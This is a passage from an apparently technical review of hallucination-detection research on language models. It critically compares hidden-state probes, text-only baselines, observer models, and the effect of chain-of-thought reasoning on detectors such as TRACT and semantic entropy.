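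All three trained probes detect associated hallucinations only weakly, but they beat guessing, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors. The sorting rule makes the task harder than it might be in practice, because it counts an error as associated only if the error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. The probes also appear to use only hidden states from before the answer begins. Davidson and colleagues found that models can often detect errors they could not avoid, so states from after the answer might provide more information.

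A single AUROC can hide the weakness. If a share $a$ of the hallucinations is associated, a detector's overall figure is

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{associated}} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{unassociated}}.$$

In LLaMA's answers $a$ is 0.16, so AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.93 would average 0.89, a respectable figure for a detector that handles one error in six badly. The share grows with the popularity of the subject. Among the least-viewed people, 94 percent of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1 percent associated ones. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 34 and 14 percent, so nearly three errors in ten were of the kind that probes tend to miss. (The formula is somewhat generous, because it takes the two AUROCs from separately trained probes. When the training data mixed both kinds of error, the AUROC on unassociated ones fell from about 0.9 to 0.8.)

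Training a model to decline to answer met the same difficulty. After training on unassociated hallucinations, LLaMA refused 82 percent of new prompts of that kind but only 28 percent of prompts that had led to associated hallucinations. It also refused 29.5 percent of the prompts it had answered correctly. Training directly on associated hallucinations raised the refusal rate for those prompts only to 33 percent.

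All of this evidence comes from two small models completing four kinds of sentence about people, and Cheang and colleagues don't claim that it extends to long answers. In that setting, it is evidence against the idea that probes detect errors regardless of their cause.

### A baseline that reads only text

High scores can also come from how a dataset was built. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detectors on six datasets using Llama-3.3-70B, and tests a few of them on eleven other open models. It separates the datasets into two groups. In four, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, someone prepared a correct and a false answer to each question in advance. The paper describes the answers in the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as freely generated and labelled afterward.

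As a control they used a score that involves no language model:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{answer}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{reference}})\big).$$

The tfidf control turns each text into a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, so its score is high when two texts share distinctive words. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a detector that scores about as well as this control on a dataset may only be detecting differences in wording.

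The control sees the reference answer, an advantage no deployed detector has. A correct answer identical to the reference scores 1 and any other answer scores less, so 0.98 is not surprising. That result points to a flaw in earlier results only if the detectors could see the reference too.

PARALLAX describes HaluEval as putting the correct and the false answer in the same prompt. That may be true of the prompts in PARALLAX, but HaluEval's own test shows the model only one of the two answers stored in each record, picked at random, and asks whether it contains a hallucination. Even with one answer per prompt, a probe could learn to tell writing styles apart rather than detect hallucinations, because ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers, while the correct ones came from an existing dataset.

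A test that doesn't involve the control gives better evidence. DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed to read how hidden states change between upper layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions. The first score is therefore a poor guide to how DRIFT would work in an assistant. The drop doesn't prove that DRIFT was responding to the wording of the prepared answers, because natural errors may be harder to detect than planted ones. Oddly, SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on the prepared answers, although it is also a trained probe on hidden states and should have been able to use the same clues in the wording.

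On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over the twelve models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat this as a genuine internal signal, but there are reasons for doubt. The labels come from an automated judge, and PARALLAX gives two values for the text-only control on this dataset, 0.77 in its main results and about 0.50 in a diagram. Ravi and colleagues also built HaluBench, released in 2024, from existing question-answering datasets, including HaluEval, so it may share some of HaluEval's stylistic clues. That would fit PARALLAX's finding that a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored higher on HaluBench (0.73) than on HaluEval itself (0.64).

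### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a collection of nearly 18,000 answers that six language models wrote from supplied passages. People marked every part of the answers that the passages did not support. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they present it as an unsolved benchmark. But in their results table, a probe that uses the variation in hidden states across ten answers scored 0.78, and a method called PRISM scored 0.39.

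The experiment used only 500 of the answers, 400 for training and 100 for testing. With about 31 test answers of one label and 69 of the other, a detector that guesses will score between roughly 0.38 and 0.62 in 19 out of 20 tests. Most of the differences between methods on this dataset could therefore be noise. The training set is also small, given that DRIFT computes 49,164 numbers for each answer.

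Li and colleagues got much better results in OpenHalDet. They had four small and mid-sized models write their own answers to RAGTruth prompts, and SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.46 in PARALLAX. MIND, a detector that learns from hidden states without human labels, scored between 0.63 and 0.84, compared with 0.51. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had rebuilt MIND themselves, which may explain part of that gap. The labels also differ, because Li and colleagues took theirs from GPT-4o-mini.

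The highest figures come from *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), which trained a simple linear probe on 15,090 human-labelled RAGTruth answers and tested it on 2,700 others. It scored between 0.88 and 0.89 with four models. Even with that much data, the probe at first partly memorised its training examples, and its AUROC was 0.09 to 0.20 higher on them than on the test answers. Limiting the number of weights it could adjust reduced the gap to about 0.01. A probe with far more inputs and only 400 examples could easily learn nothing useful, so the low scores in PARALLAX are weak evidence that the hidden states contain no signal.

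PARALLAX's broader warning still holds after this correction. Readers can learn little from a detector's published AUROC unless they know who wrote the answers, who labelled them and how many there were.

### New tasks, datasets and languages

If a model's hidden states held a general record of falsehood, a detector should be able to read it in any kind of task. Li and colleagues trained and tested each detector separately on 17 datasets. The AUROC of SAPLMA, one of the probes, was between 0.86 and 0.93 for calls to software tools, between 0.60 and 0.73 for computer code, and between 0.57 and 0.67 for summaries. On summaries by Llama-3.2-3B, a version of SelfCheckGPT, which reads no hidden states, had the highest AUROC, at 0.70. Each probe had trained on the same task it was tested on, so the signal itself must be stronger or easier to find in some tasks than in others.

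Moving a trained probe to a new dataset is a harder test. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu did this with DRIFT, most scores were close to 0.5, except for the move from HaluEval to HaluBench, and a few were well below it. The probe trained on medical questions scored 0.33 on HaluBench, so it tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than hallucinations. The small training sets limit what these figures show, but Mrykhin and Malykh also found transfer between very different datasets difficult.

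In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested whether a hallucination detector trained in one language works in another. They translated TruthfulQA into Arabic and kept the 772 questions that still made sense. Six models answered the questions in each language, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. They then trained a small neural network to detect hallucinations from token probabilities and from changes in hidden states and attention between layers. The table gives the network's AUROC when it was trained and tested in the same language and in different ones.

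| Model | English only | Arabic only | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

With Phi-4-mini, a detector trained only on English did as well on Arabic as one trained on Arabic. With SILMA-9B, a model adapted for Arabic, detectors trained on either language worked well on that language but did slightly worse than guessing on the other. Alansari and colleagues attribute the difference to how similarly a model represents the two languages. Phi-4-mini's English and Arabic features overlapped closely, while those of the Arabic-focused models overlapped only partly.

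Even the good results needed each language's features to be rescaled separately before the detector was applied, because Arabic tokens get systematically lower probabilities than English ones. A user could do the same with a set of unlabelled answers in the new language, but not with only the first answer.

They also tested the detectors on HalluScore, a set of questions written in Arabic. For four of the six models, training on the translated TruthfulQA gave better results on HalluScore than training on HalluScore itself. Phi-4-mini's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72. They suggest that HalluScore's questions are more ambiguous and make poor training examples. The test set may also contain too few correct answers for a reliable AUROC. Phi-4-mini's detector got an F1 score of 97.8 percent every time, which is what it would get by flagging every answer if about 96 percent of them were hallucinations.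 That would leave about nine correct answers among 206.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. Obeso and colleagues' probes carried over from general questions to medicine and mathematics, and Phi-4-mini's detector carried over between languages, which suggests that probes learn more than the quirks of one dataset. But SILMA-9B's detector failed to carry over between languages despite working well within each one, so good results within a language don't guarantee transfer.

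### Reading one model's errors in another model

All the probes in the previous section were meant to read the model that wrote the answer. In two studies from 2026, researchers gave the finished text to a second model, which they call an observer, and trained the probe on the observer's hidden states.

Rathmayr and colleagues used an observer model to get the RAGTruth results described above. The observer receives the passages, the question and the answer in one run and writes nothing. The probe reads the average hidden state of the answer's tokens at a middle layer. One probe works for all six models that wrote the answers, and leaving one of those models out of the training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.02. Like LLM-Check, the method works on text from closed commercial models.

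The observer's size hardly mattered. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.879 and one with 14 billion scored 0.894. Summaries were the hardest task, at 0.77 to 0.84. The probes' results also depended on how often a writer hallucinated. For two writers with a rate near 10 percent, the F1 score at the standard threshold was only about 0.40, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 overall.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether any part of the answer lacked support, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This gave AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.73, at least 0.17 below the probe's on the same model. The observers had no chance to reason in writing, so the test doesn't measure a written self-check. It shows that a model's hidden state can contain useful information about an answer that is missing from its one-word verdict.

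That information is not necessarily about the model's own errors, because the observers had made none. RAGTruth also tests whether the passages support an answer, not whether the answer is true. An observer given the passages could detect an unsupported claim by comparing the answer with them, without knowing anything about the subject.

A direct comparison also requires a probe on the model that wrote the answers. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) makes this comparison using RAGTruth answers by Mistral 7B. The task was to detect the exact token where each hallucination begins. One set of detectors used Mistral's own hidden states, and the other used those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the AUC-PR for each. Random guessing would score 0.005, because only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began a hallucination.

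| Classifier | Reading Mistral 7B, the writer | Reading SmolLM2, the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network over the whole answer | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with rules for the order of labels | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with label rules and attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| Adapted BERT language model with label rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

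The observer scored higher with three classifiers and the writer with two. The gap between the best scores (0.242 and 0.221) could easily be due to chance, since there were so few positive tokens and only one training run for each, and Gupta and Buscaldi call the evidence preliminary. Still, the writer's hidden states gave no clear advantage, even over those of a model a quarter of the size.

Gupta and Buscaldi chose which layers to read by picking those where factual and hallucinated text differed most. When they later tried one random set of layers on SmolLM2's own answers, most classifiers matched or improved on their original precision and recall. This makes it harder to say that particular layers hold a special hallucination signal.

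Two other results fit the same pattern. Obeso and colleagues' adapter probes worked nearly as well on text from other models, in a test of facts with no passages to compare. PARALLAX probably used observers too, although it doesn't describe them that way. Its twelve models must mostly have been reading text they had not written, because HaluBench supplies finished answers. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 0.90 on HaluBench, almost as high as Llama-3.3-70B.

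If an observer model can detect an error as well as the model that wrote it, the signal does not depend on information that only the writer has about making the error. A simpler explanation is that both models learned from similar text and process unfamiliar or poorly supported claims in similar ways. The probe then measures how a broadly trained model processes the claim, whichever model wrote it. The signal still reflects a kind of knowledge, but about the claim rather than the model's own state.

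The signal could still include some self-knowledge. A model's hidden states before it answers might reflect what that particular model has learned, which an observer with different training could not supply. Cheang and colleagues' probe outperformed page views on unassociated hallucinations, 0.93 to 0.87, and part of that margin may be specific to the model. To find out, researchers would have to compare writer and observer on questions where only one of them has learned the fact. Where their knowledge overlaps, similar scores would fit either explanation.

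### Whether a probe can measure belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, raised a more general objection before most of these experiments. They trained probes using the SAPLMA method and found that the probes failed to generalise in very basic ways, for example to negated versions of the kind of statement used in training. A probe that had found the model's view of what is true should also work on negated statements.

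They also argue that passing such a test would not be enough. Training rewards a probe for detecting any property that separates the true examples from the false ones. If the true statements in a dataset are also the familiar ones, a probe that detects familiarity will score as well as one that detects truth, and we can't use the labels to determine which property it detects. Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that one such property is the recall of something about the subject, and include examples where this recall does not correspond to truth.

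Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question, and they reject several arguments that the models have none. They claim that a successful probe doesn't answer that question.

Researchers who build probes have replied to both parts of the objection. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explain the failure on negations by showing that hidden states separate true from false statements along two directions. One works for both affirmative and negated statements, and the other reverses for negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two directions. Their classifier, trained on both kinds of statement, reached 94 percent accuracy.

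In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the direction their probe had found was merely correlated with truth. When they shifted the model's hidden states along that direction, the model began to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. A property that only happened to accompany truth in the dataset probably would not have this effect, so the direction seems to play some part in how the model handles truth.

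That is a good reply to the objection that probes only detect accidental patterns in the data, but it helps less with hallucinations. If a model has wrongly learned from its training that the Suez Canal opened in 1896, it will represent that statement as true, and even a probe that reads this representation perfectly will not flag the error.

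## Detection when the assistant reasons at length before answering

Most of the experiments described so far tested detectors on answers that a model gave directly. Many assistants now write out their reasoning before answering, which usually makes them more accurate but also changes the text and internal signals that detectors rely on.

### Fewer errors, given with more confidence

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng and colleagues first gave open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a prompt to reason before answering. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each option and measured how well these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows two of the models. The second, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a small model trained to reason at length.

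| Model and questions | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning | AUROC, no reasoning | AUROC, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.860 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% | 95.0% | 0.798 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU (broad knowledge) | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek distilled, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 0.782 | 0.702 |
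| DeepSeek distilled, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% | 72.4% | 0.731 | 0.683 |
| DeepSeek distilled, MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.718 | 0.642 |

When the models reasoned before answering, accuracy rose and AUROC fell in every row of the table. Entropy also fell, so the models had become more confident. After reasoning, the DeepSeek model had lower entropy than Llama, although it made more mistakes.

One likely reason is that the model generates its answer based on the reasoning it has already written. If that reasoning ends with "so the canal opened in 1896", the answer is almost certain to be 1896, even if the model gave that date a low probability at the start. The probability of the answer then depends mostly on how well it fits the reasoning.

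The drop of 0.086 on ARC-Challenge, in the first row of the table, could be due to chance, because Llama got only about 27 of the 1,172 questions wrong after reasoning. The drop on MMLU is smaller but very unlikely to be due to chance, because it is based on about 1,200 errors.

AUROC can also fall without any single error becoming harder to detect. If reasoning corrects the mistakes the model was unsure about, the remaining mistakes will be ones it was confident about. To tell whether errors have become harder to detect or only the mix of errors has changed, researchers have to compare the same questions with and without reasoning. Cheng and colleagues did this in part, by plotting the DeepSeek model's probabilities for the questions it got wrong after reasoning. Wrong answers tended to get lower probabilities than answers in general without reasoning, but similarly high ones with it. Both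 effects probably contribute to the fall in AUROC.

### How often detectors got worse, and by how much

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested eight detectors, but no trained probes, on questions with free-text answers and on news summaries. They used four models, four datasets, three prompts that ask for reasoning and two rules for labelling answers as correct. With the eight detectors, this makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 8 = 768 comparisons of answers with and without reasoning. To get direct answers from the DeepSeek model, they inserted an empty reasoning section and let the model continue from there.

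AUROC fell in 440 of the 726 comparisons with published results, or 61 percent. Dividing by all 768 comparisons gives 57 percent, which is too low because the paper gives results for only 54 of the 96 settings of one detector, Verbalized Certainty, which asks the model how confident it is.

A count treats a fall of 0.001 the same as a fall of 0.2. The paper's appendix lists the AUROCs, so we can also average the changes. In the table, one point is 0.01 of AUROC. (The eighth detector, Sharpness, gave almost the same values as perplexity.)

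| Detector | What it uses | Settings where AUROC fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Certainty | the model's stated confidence | 42 of 54 | −3.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | a model's judgement of agreement with other samples | 68 of 96 | −2.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | contradictions with other samples | 56 of 96 | −1.2 |
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 64 of 96 | −0.9 |
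| Hidden Score | hidden states of one answer | 53 of 96 | 0.0 |
| EigenScore | hidden states of several answers | 48 of 96 | +0.2 |
| Attention score | attention within one answer | 41 of 96 | +1.2 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning harms self-evaluation and internal-state methods most, while methods that compare several samples are more robust. The figures support the first half of this for self-evaluation, since the two detectors that ask a model for its opinion lost the most. They don't support a general claim about internal states. The attention score, which uses nothing else, fell least often and improved on average, whereas SelfCheckGPT-NLI, one of the supposedly robust methods, lost slightly more than perplexity. (The attention score remained a weak detector, with an average AUROC of about 0.60 before reasoning and 0.62 after it.)

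The changes also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Verbalized Certainty lost about 7 points on both Llama models but gained 2.5 on Mistral 7B. SelfCheckGPT-Prompt lost about 4 points on the three smaller models but gained almost 1 point on Llama-3.1-70B, the largest. On one dataset, the attention score for the DeepSeek model fell from 0.73 to about 0.51, close to chance.

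The labelling rule mattered at least as much as the type of detector. One rule compared an answer's wording with the reference, and the other used a similarity score to compare their meanings. Excluding Verbalized Certainty, reasoning lowered AUROC in 221 of 336 settings under the first rule and in 177, just over half, under the second. For the DeepSeek model's answers to TriviaQA, reasoning lowered the AUROC of perplexity by 2 to 3 points under the first rule and raised it by 14 to 18 points under the second. The answers and their perplexities were the same under both rules, so only the labels can explain the difference.

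Neither rule is clearly better. On 150 answers that people had also rated, the automatic scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.66 to 0.69. The rule based on meaning gave an odd result on HaluEval: two of the reasoning prompts nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, from 40 to about 78 percent, while the third left it at 39. Under word matching, all three prompts raised accuracy from 30 to about 37 percent. The similarity score may have reflected the form of the answers as well as their content.

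One example illustrates how reasoning can affect self-evaluation. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model prompted to reason gave a wrong answer and cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", although it had not looked anything up. Its stated certainty was 1.0, compared with 0.2 without reasoning. The text it assessed to produce the higher score included the false claim that these sources supported the answer.

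Cheng and colleagues use the same question to show why comparing samples can still work. The correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of the 15 samples drawn for EigenScore and in 1 of the 20 drawn for SelfCheckGPT-NLI. But one differing sample in 20 is a weak signal. If the other 19 had all named the same wrong film, a detector that averages over the samples would have given that film a score of about 0.05.

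Reasoning also shifts the range in which scores fall. For the Llama model, the Hidden Score and the attention score varied widely among wrong answers when the model answered directly and clustered tightly when it reasoned first. This doesn't in itself lower AUROC, but a fixed threshold chosen on direct answers could flag nearly every reasoned answer or almost none.

### Whether the detector reads the reasoning or only the answer

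Some newer detectors compare or score the reasoning itself, but even one that does well may be using only the final answer. For instance, if ten samples from a model end in five different answers, at least four of the samples must be wrong, and a detector can detect this disagreement without using the reasoning steps.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, propose two tests to tell these cases apart. Both change the end of the response and leave the reasoning alone:

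1. FORCE replaces the final answer of every response with the correct one, written in a standard form.
2. REMOVE deletes the lines that announce an answer, such as "The answer is 12".

Each response keeps its original label. If a model's reasoning led to 14 and the correct answer was 12, FORCE makes the response end in 12, but the response is still labeled incorrect. A detector that scores the reasoning should rank the responses about as well as before, but one that depends on the final answer should lose its advantage.

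They applied the tests to five models on four benchmarks: puzzles about who holds which object after a series of swaps, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-500), and questions about cause and effect. Every detector received the same ten sampled responses per question. The table averages the published AUROCs over all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. TRACT is the researchers' own detector.

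| Detector | What it compares across samples | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match repetition | whether the answers are identical | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Semantic negentropy | how many different meanings occur | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | numerical summaries of the texts | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| RACE | reasoning paths, answers and how they fit together | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Non-contradiction | whether the texts contradict each other | 0.55 | 0.55 |
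| Cosine similarity | numerical summaries of the texts | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | similarity of the words in context | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| TRACT | style and vocabulary of the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The first result follows from the design. Once FORCE has made all ten answers identical, a detector that counts identical answers gives every question the same score, so its AUROC has to be 0.50.

The result for RACE is more informative because RACE was designed to assess reasoning. On the science questions with Google's Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC was 0.24 under FORCE, far worse than guessing, and 0.59 under REMOVE. On the swap puzzles with the same model, it scored higher under FORCE (0.76) than under REMOVE (0.55). The reasoning was the same in both tests, so RACE must depend heavily on how the response ends.

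Semantic negentropy scored 0.50 under FORCE on mathematics with all five models, but up to 0.80 under REMOVE. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute such shifts to the format or availability of the final answer. Another possible explanation is that REMOVE leaves much of the answer in place, because the last line of working in a mathematics problem usually contains the result. A detector can still find it there after the statement of the final answer is removed.

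Failing these tests is a fault only if a detector is meant to judge reasoning. A detector that uses the final answer is fine for someone who only wants to know whether to trust that answer. FORCE even penalises a detector for judging the answer correctly, because the forced answer is true but the response is still labelled incorrect. The tests are more relevant when a detector is claimed to explain what went wrong. If it flags a response because the samples reached different answers, the flag doesn't show the user that, say, the third step was unsound.

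The tests covered only detectors that need no input besides text. We don't yet know how probes, or judges that write out their reasons, would perform under FORCE and REMOVE.

### TRACT

TRACT, short for Trace Rhetorical and Coherence Trajectory, starts from the idea that correct reasoning tends to settle, while incorrect reasoning wanders. It measures this with eleven simple statistics and needs no second language model:

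1. Sample ten responses, split each into steps and delete the steps that announce an answer.
2. Compute three statistics on coherence: how often the model asks itself questions, how many words it uses per step and how often a step is no longer than the one before.
3. Compute five on structure, including whether words such as "maybe" and "however" become more frequent as the reasoning goes on and how many steps the longest response has.
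4. Compute three on content, which measure how far the samples differ in vocabulary at the midpoint and at the end, and how often a response returns to the same name.
5. Put the statistics on a common scale and add them up within each group, with a plus or minus sign fixed in advance.

The vocabulary measure uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two steps share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. If the middle step of one sample contains "Alice", "Bob", "swap" and "ball", and the middle step of another contains "Alice", "Claire", "ball" and "book", they share 2 of 6 words. The similarity is 0.33 and the difference is 0.67. TRACT averages the difference over all pairs of samples.

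The three group totals then combine into one score:

$$\text{TRACT} = s_{\text{structure}} + (1 - \alpha)(s_{\text{coherence}} + s_{\text{content}}), \qquad \alpha = \exp\left(-\frac{(\bar{w} - 28)^2}{100}\right),$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average number of words per step. At 28 words, $\alpha$ is 1 and only structure counts. At 14 words, $\alpha$ is 0.14 and the other two groups keep 86 percent of their weight. The purpose is to ignore cues whose meaning changes with style. A question in terse working may be a sign of confusion, but in a long explanatory paragraph it may just introduce the next point.

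TRACT had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 20 settings under FORCE and in 14 under REMOVE. Its AUROC ranged from 0.84 on the swap puzzles with NVIDIA's Nemotron-30B to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, on the same puzzles with Amazon's Nova Pro.

TRACT is stable partly because it discards the lines that announce an answer, so changing or deleting those lines often can't affect it. On two of the four benchmarks, its scores under the two tests are identical. On the other two, it depended more on the answer. Its average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.79 for unaltered responses to 0.72 under FORCE, and with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B it fell from 0.81 to 0.69. Some information about the answer must have reached TRACT through the remaining steps.

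The content group alone scored 0.80 on mathematics, the same as the full detector. This group mainly measures whether independent samples use the same words, so on this benchmark TRACT works largely as a consistency check and, like other such checks, misses errors that every sample repeats. On the questions about cause and effect, the structure group scored highest, at 0.66.

In a separate experiment on unaltered responses, Zollicoffer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to combine TRACT with one other detector. Adding exact-match repetition, which uses only the final answers, raised the average AUROC over the five models from 0.70 to 0.79. The answers evidently contain a good deal of information that the style of the reasoning doesn't, so a detector should use both if accuracy is the only goal.

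None of TRACT's statistics tests whether a step is valid. A response that is concise, well organised and consistent across samples will get a low score even if its first premise is false. The researchers acknowledge this and add that their tests can rule out some kinds of dependence on the answer but can't show that a detector checks the logic.

### What goes wrong in long chains

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* examines the chains in which hallucinations arise. Its researchers wanted a subject where they could settle every question from known documents, so they used the Requests for Comments (RFCs), the published specifications of internet protocols. They asked 1,515 questions, kept five answers to each and divided them into four groups:

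- 439 questions based on correct facts that the model answered wrongly
- 500 such questions that it answered correctly
- 484 questions with false statements built in, where the model went along with the error
- 92 questions of the same kind where it rejected the error

The researchers generated 863 questions containing false premises, and the model clearly rejected the premise in only about 11 percent of them. They attribute this to the model's tendency to stay consistent with the prompt.

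Wrong answers to the sound questions came with longer and more hesitant reasoning. Their chains contained an average of 53 claims and 37 hedging words such as "perhaps", compared with 37 claims and 17 hedging words for correct answers. The model also went back over earlier claims about twice as many times per chain. Some of the difference in hedging is due to length, but wrong answers still had about 50 percent more hedging words per claim. This fits TRACT's assumption that unsettled reasoning is a warning sign.

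The audit concludes that this reflection amplifies hallucinations, because the model becomes more confident in a false claim each time it revisits the claim without new evidence. The counts alone can't establish this. A model may reflect more on questions that are difficult for it, in which case reflection and error would occur together even if neither caused the other.

The questions with built-in errors contained about three false statements each. In the reasoning chains that ended in a hallucination, the model still corrected or rejected about three quarters of these statements, but it also introduced about five false claims of its own. In some cases it identified the error in the prompt and then made up facts to support the prompt. A detector that checked only whether the model had identified the error would have passed these answers.

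The researchers also inserted a correction at one of three points in a hallucinated chain of reasoning and let the model continue. The model accepted 72 percent of the corrections, but only 22.5 percent of all corrections led to a correct final answer. Early corrections had more effect than late ones. Finding a false step is therefore not enough to repair the answer, because the model may accept the correction and still reach the same conclusion or make a new mistake.

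The audit then tested seven detectors on these long answers.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught | Accuracy | AUROC | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 84% | 53% | 0.53 | minutes |
| Attention strength | 62% | 54% | 0.46 | minutes |
| Spectral entropy | 92% | 62% | 0.50 | minutes |
| HDM2 (a trained evaluation model) | 33% | 37% | 0.45 | minutes |
| CCP (token probabilities adjusted for meaning) | 10% | 43% | 0.41 | hours |
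| SelfCheckGPT | 77% | 55% | 0.71 | hours |
| Semantic entropy | 82% | 79% | 0.85 | days |

The three detectors based on internal signals did little or no better than guessing. Spectral entropy caught 92 percent of the hallucinations only because it flagged most answers. If half the test answers were hallucinations, its accuracy of 62 percent implies that it also flagged about 69 percent of the correct answers.

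The paper's introduction states that the alternatives to the best method had AUROCs below 0.55, and concludes that detectors are less reliable and interpretable than researchers had assumed. But some alternatives scored higher in the paper's own results, with SelfCheckGPT reaching 0.71 and semantic entropy 0.85. As in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, comparing samples worked better than measuring the model's confidence in its tokens. However, computing semantic entropy for one input of 1,014 tokens could take two hours.

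Even the good result for semantic entropy needs caution, because the test may have included only 19 answers, 11 of them hallucinations and 8 correct. All four published figures match what such a test could give. Accuracy would be 15 out of 19, the share of hallucinations caught 9 out of 11, and the AUROC 75 out of 88 pairs. A larger test could produce the same fractions, but with only 19 answers, the margin of error on the AUROC would be about 0.17 in either direction.

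The audit also describes how semantic entropy can fail. In some hallucinated chains, the model kept trying to fix the same false claim. This made its samples more alike, so their entropy was lower than that of correct answers, and the detector would have rated them as safe.

For interpretability, the audit is more useful as a method of reading reasoning chains than as a test of detectors. It shows which claims a chain introduces, revisits and drops, without access to the model's internals. But it depends on the written text, and the researchers found that the final answer often diverged from the reasoning before it.

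### Following the reasoning step by step

Detectors that score a finished response can't show when it went wrong. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the audit, trained probes that update their scores after every sentence.

They distinguish an error in the current step from the state of the reasoning as a whole. Suppose the question is how long the Suez Canal had been open in 1910:

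| Step | Does this step introduce an error? | Does an error affect the reasoning so far? |
|---|---|---|
| The canal opened in 1896. | yes | yes |
| From 1896 to 1910 is 14 years. | no | yes |
| But wait, the canal opened in 1869. | no | no |
| From 1869 to 1910 is 41 years. | no | no |

The second step is a correct subtraction, so a detector that checked only that step should find no error. The conclusion is still wrong because it relies on the error in the first step.

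A first probe scores the current step using a weighted average of the hidden states of the step's tokens. Later tokens get more weight because they can draw on earlier ones and so tend to summarise the step better. The last token gets about 2.7 times the weight of the first. In a three-token step, the weights would be 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. The average leaves out previous steps because, if it included them, each new step would change it less as the chain grew.

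A second probe estimates the state of the reasoning so far. It receives the same average together with the first probe's score, and its training gives extra weight to the final step, where the state should match the correctness of the answer. A further penalty applies when the step score $c^{\text{step}}$ is higher than the overall score $c^{\text{prefix}}$:

$$L_{\text{sync}} = \sum_t \max\left(0,\ c_t^{\text{step}} - c_t^{\text{prefix}}\right)^2 \left(c_t^{\text{step}}\right)^2.$$

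If the step score is 0.9 and the overall score is 0.3, the penalty is 0.6² × 0.9² = 0.29. If the scores are 0.4 and 0.1, the penalty is only 0.014, so low step scores have little influence. There is no penalty when the step score is low and the overall score is high. The overall score can therefore stay high through a harmless step, such as the subtraction above, and can fall later if the reasoning recovers.

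Lu and colleagues collected about 8,200 usable chains from three small open models answering questions that require several facts or steps. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 labelled every step, and people checked a sample. The table gives AUROCs for the first probe and for the second probe's verdict at the end of the chain. The simple average is a version of the probe whose input weights all tokens so far equally.

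| Model | Errors in single steps | Final verdict | Final verdict, simple average | Final verdict, LLM-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

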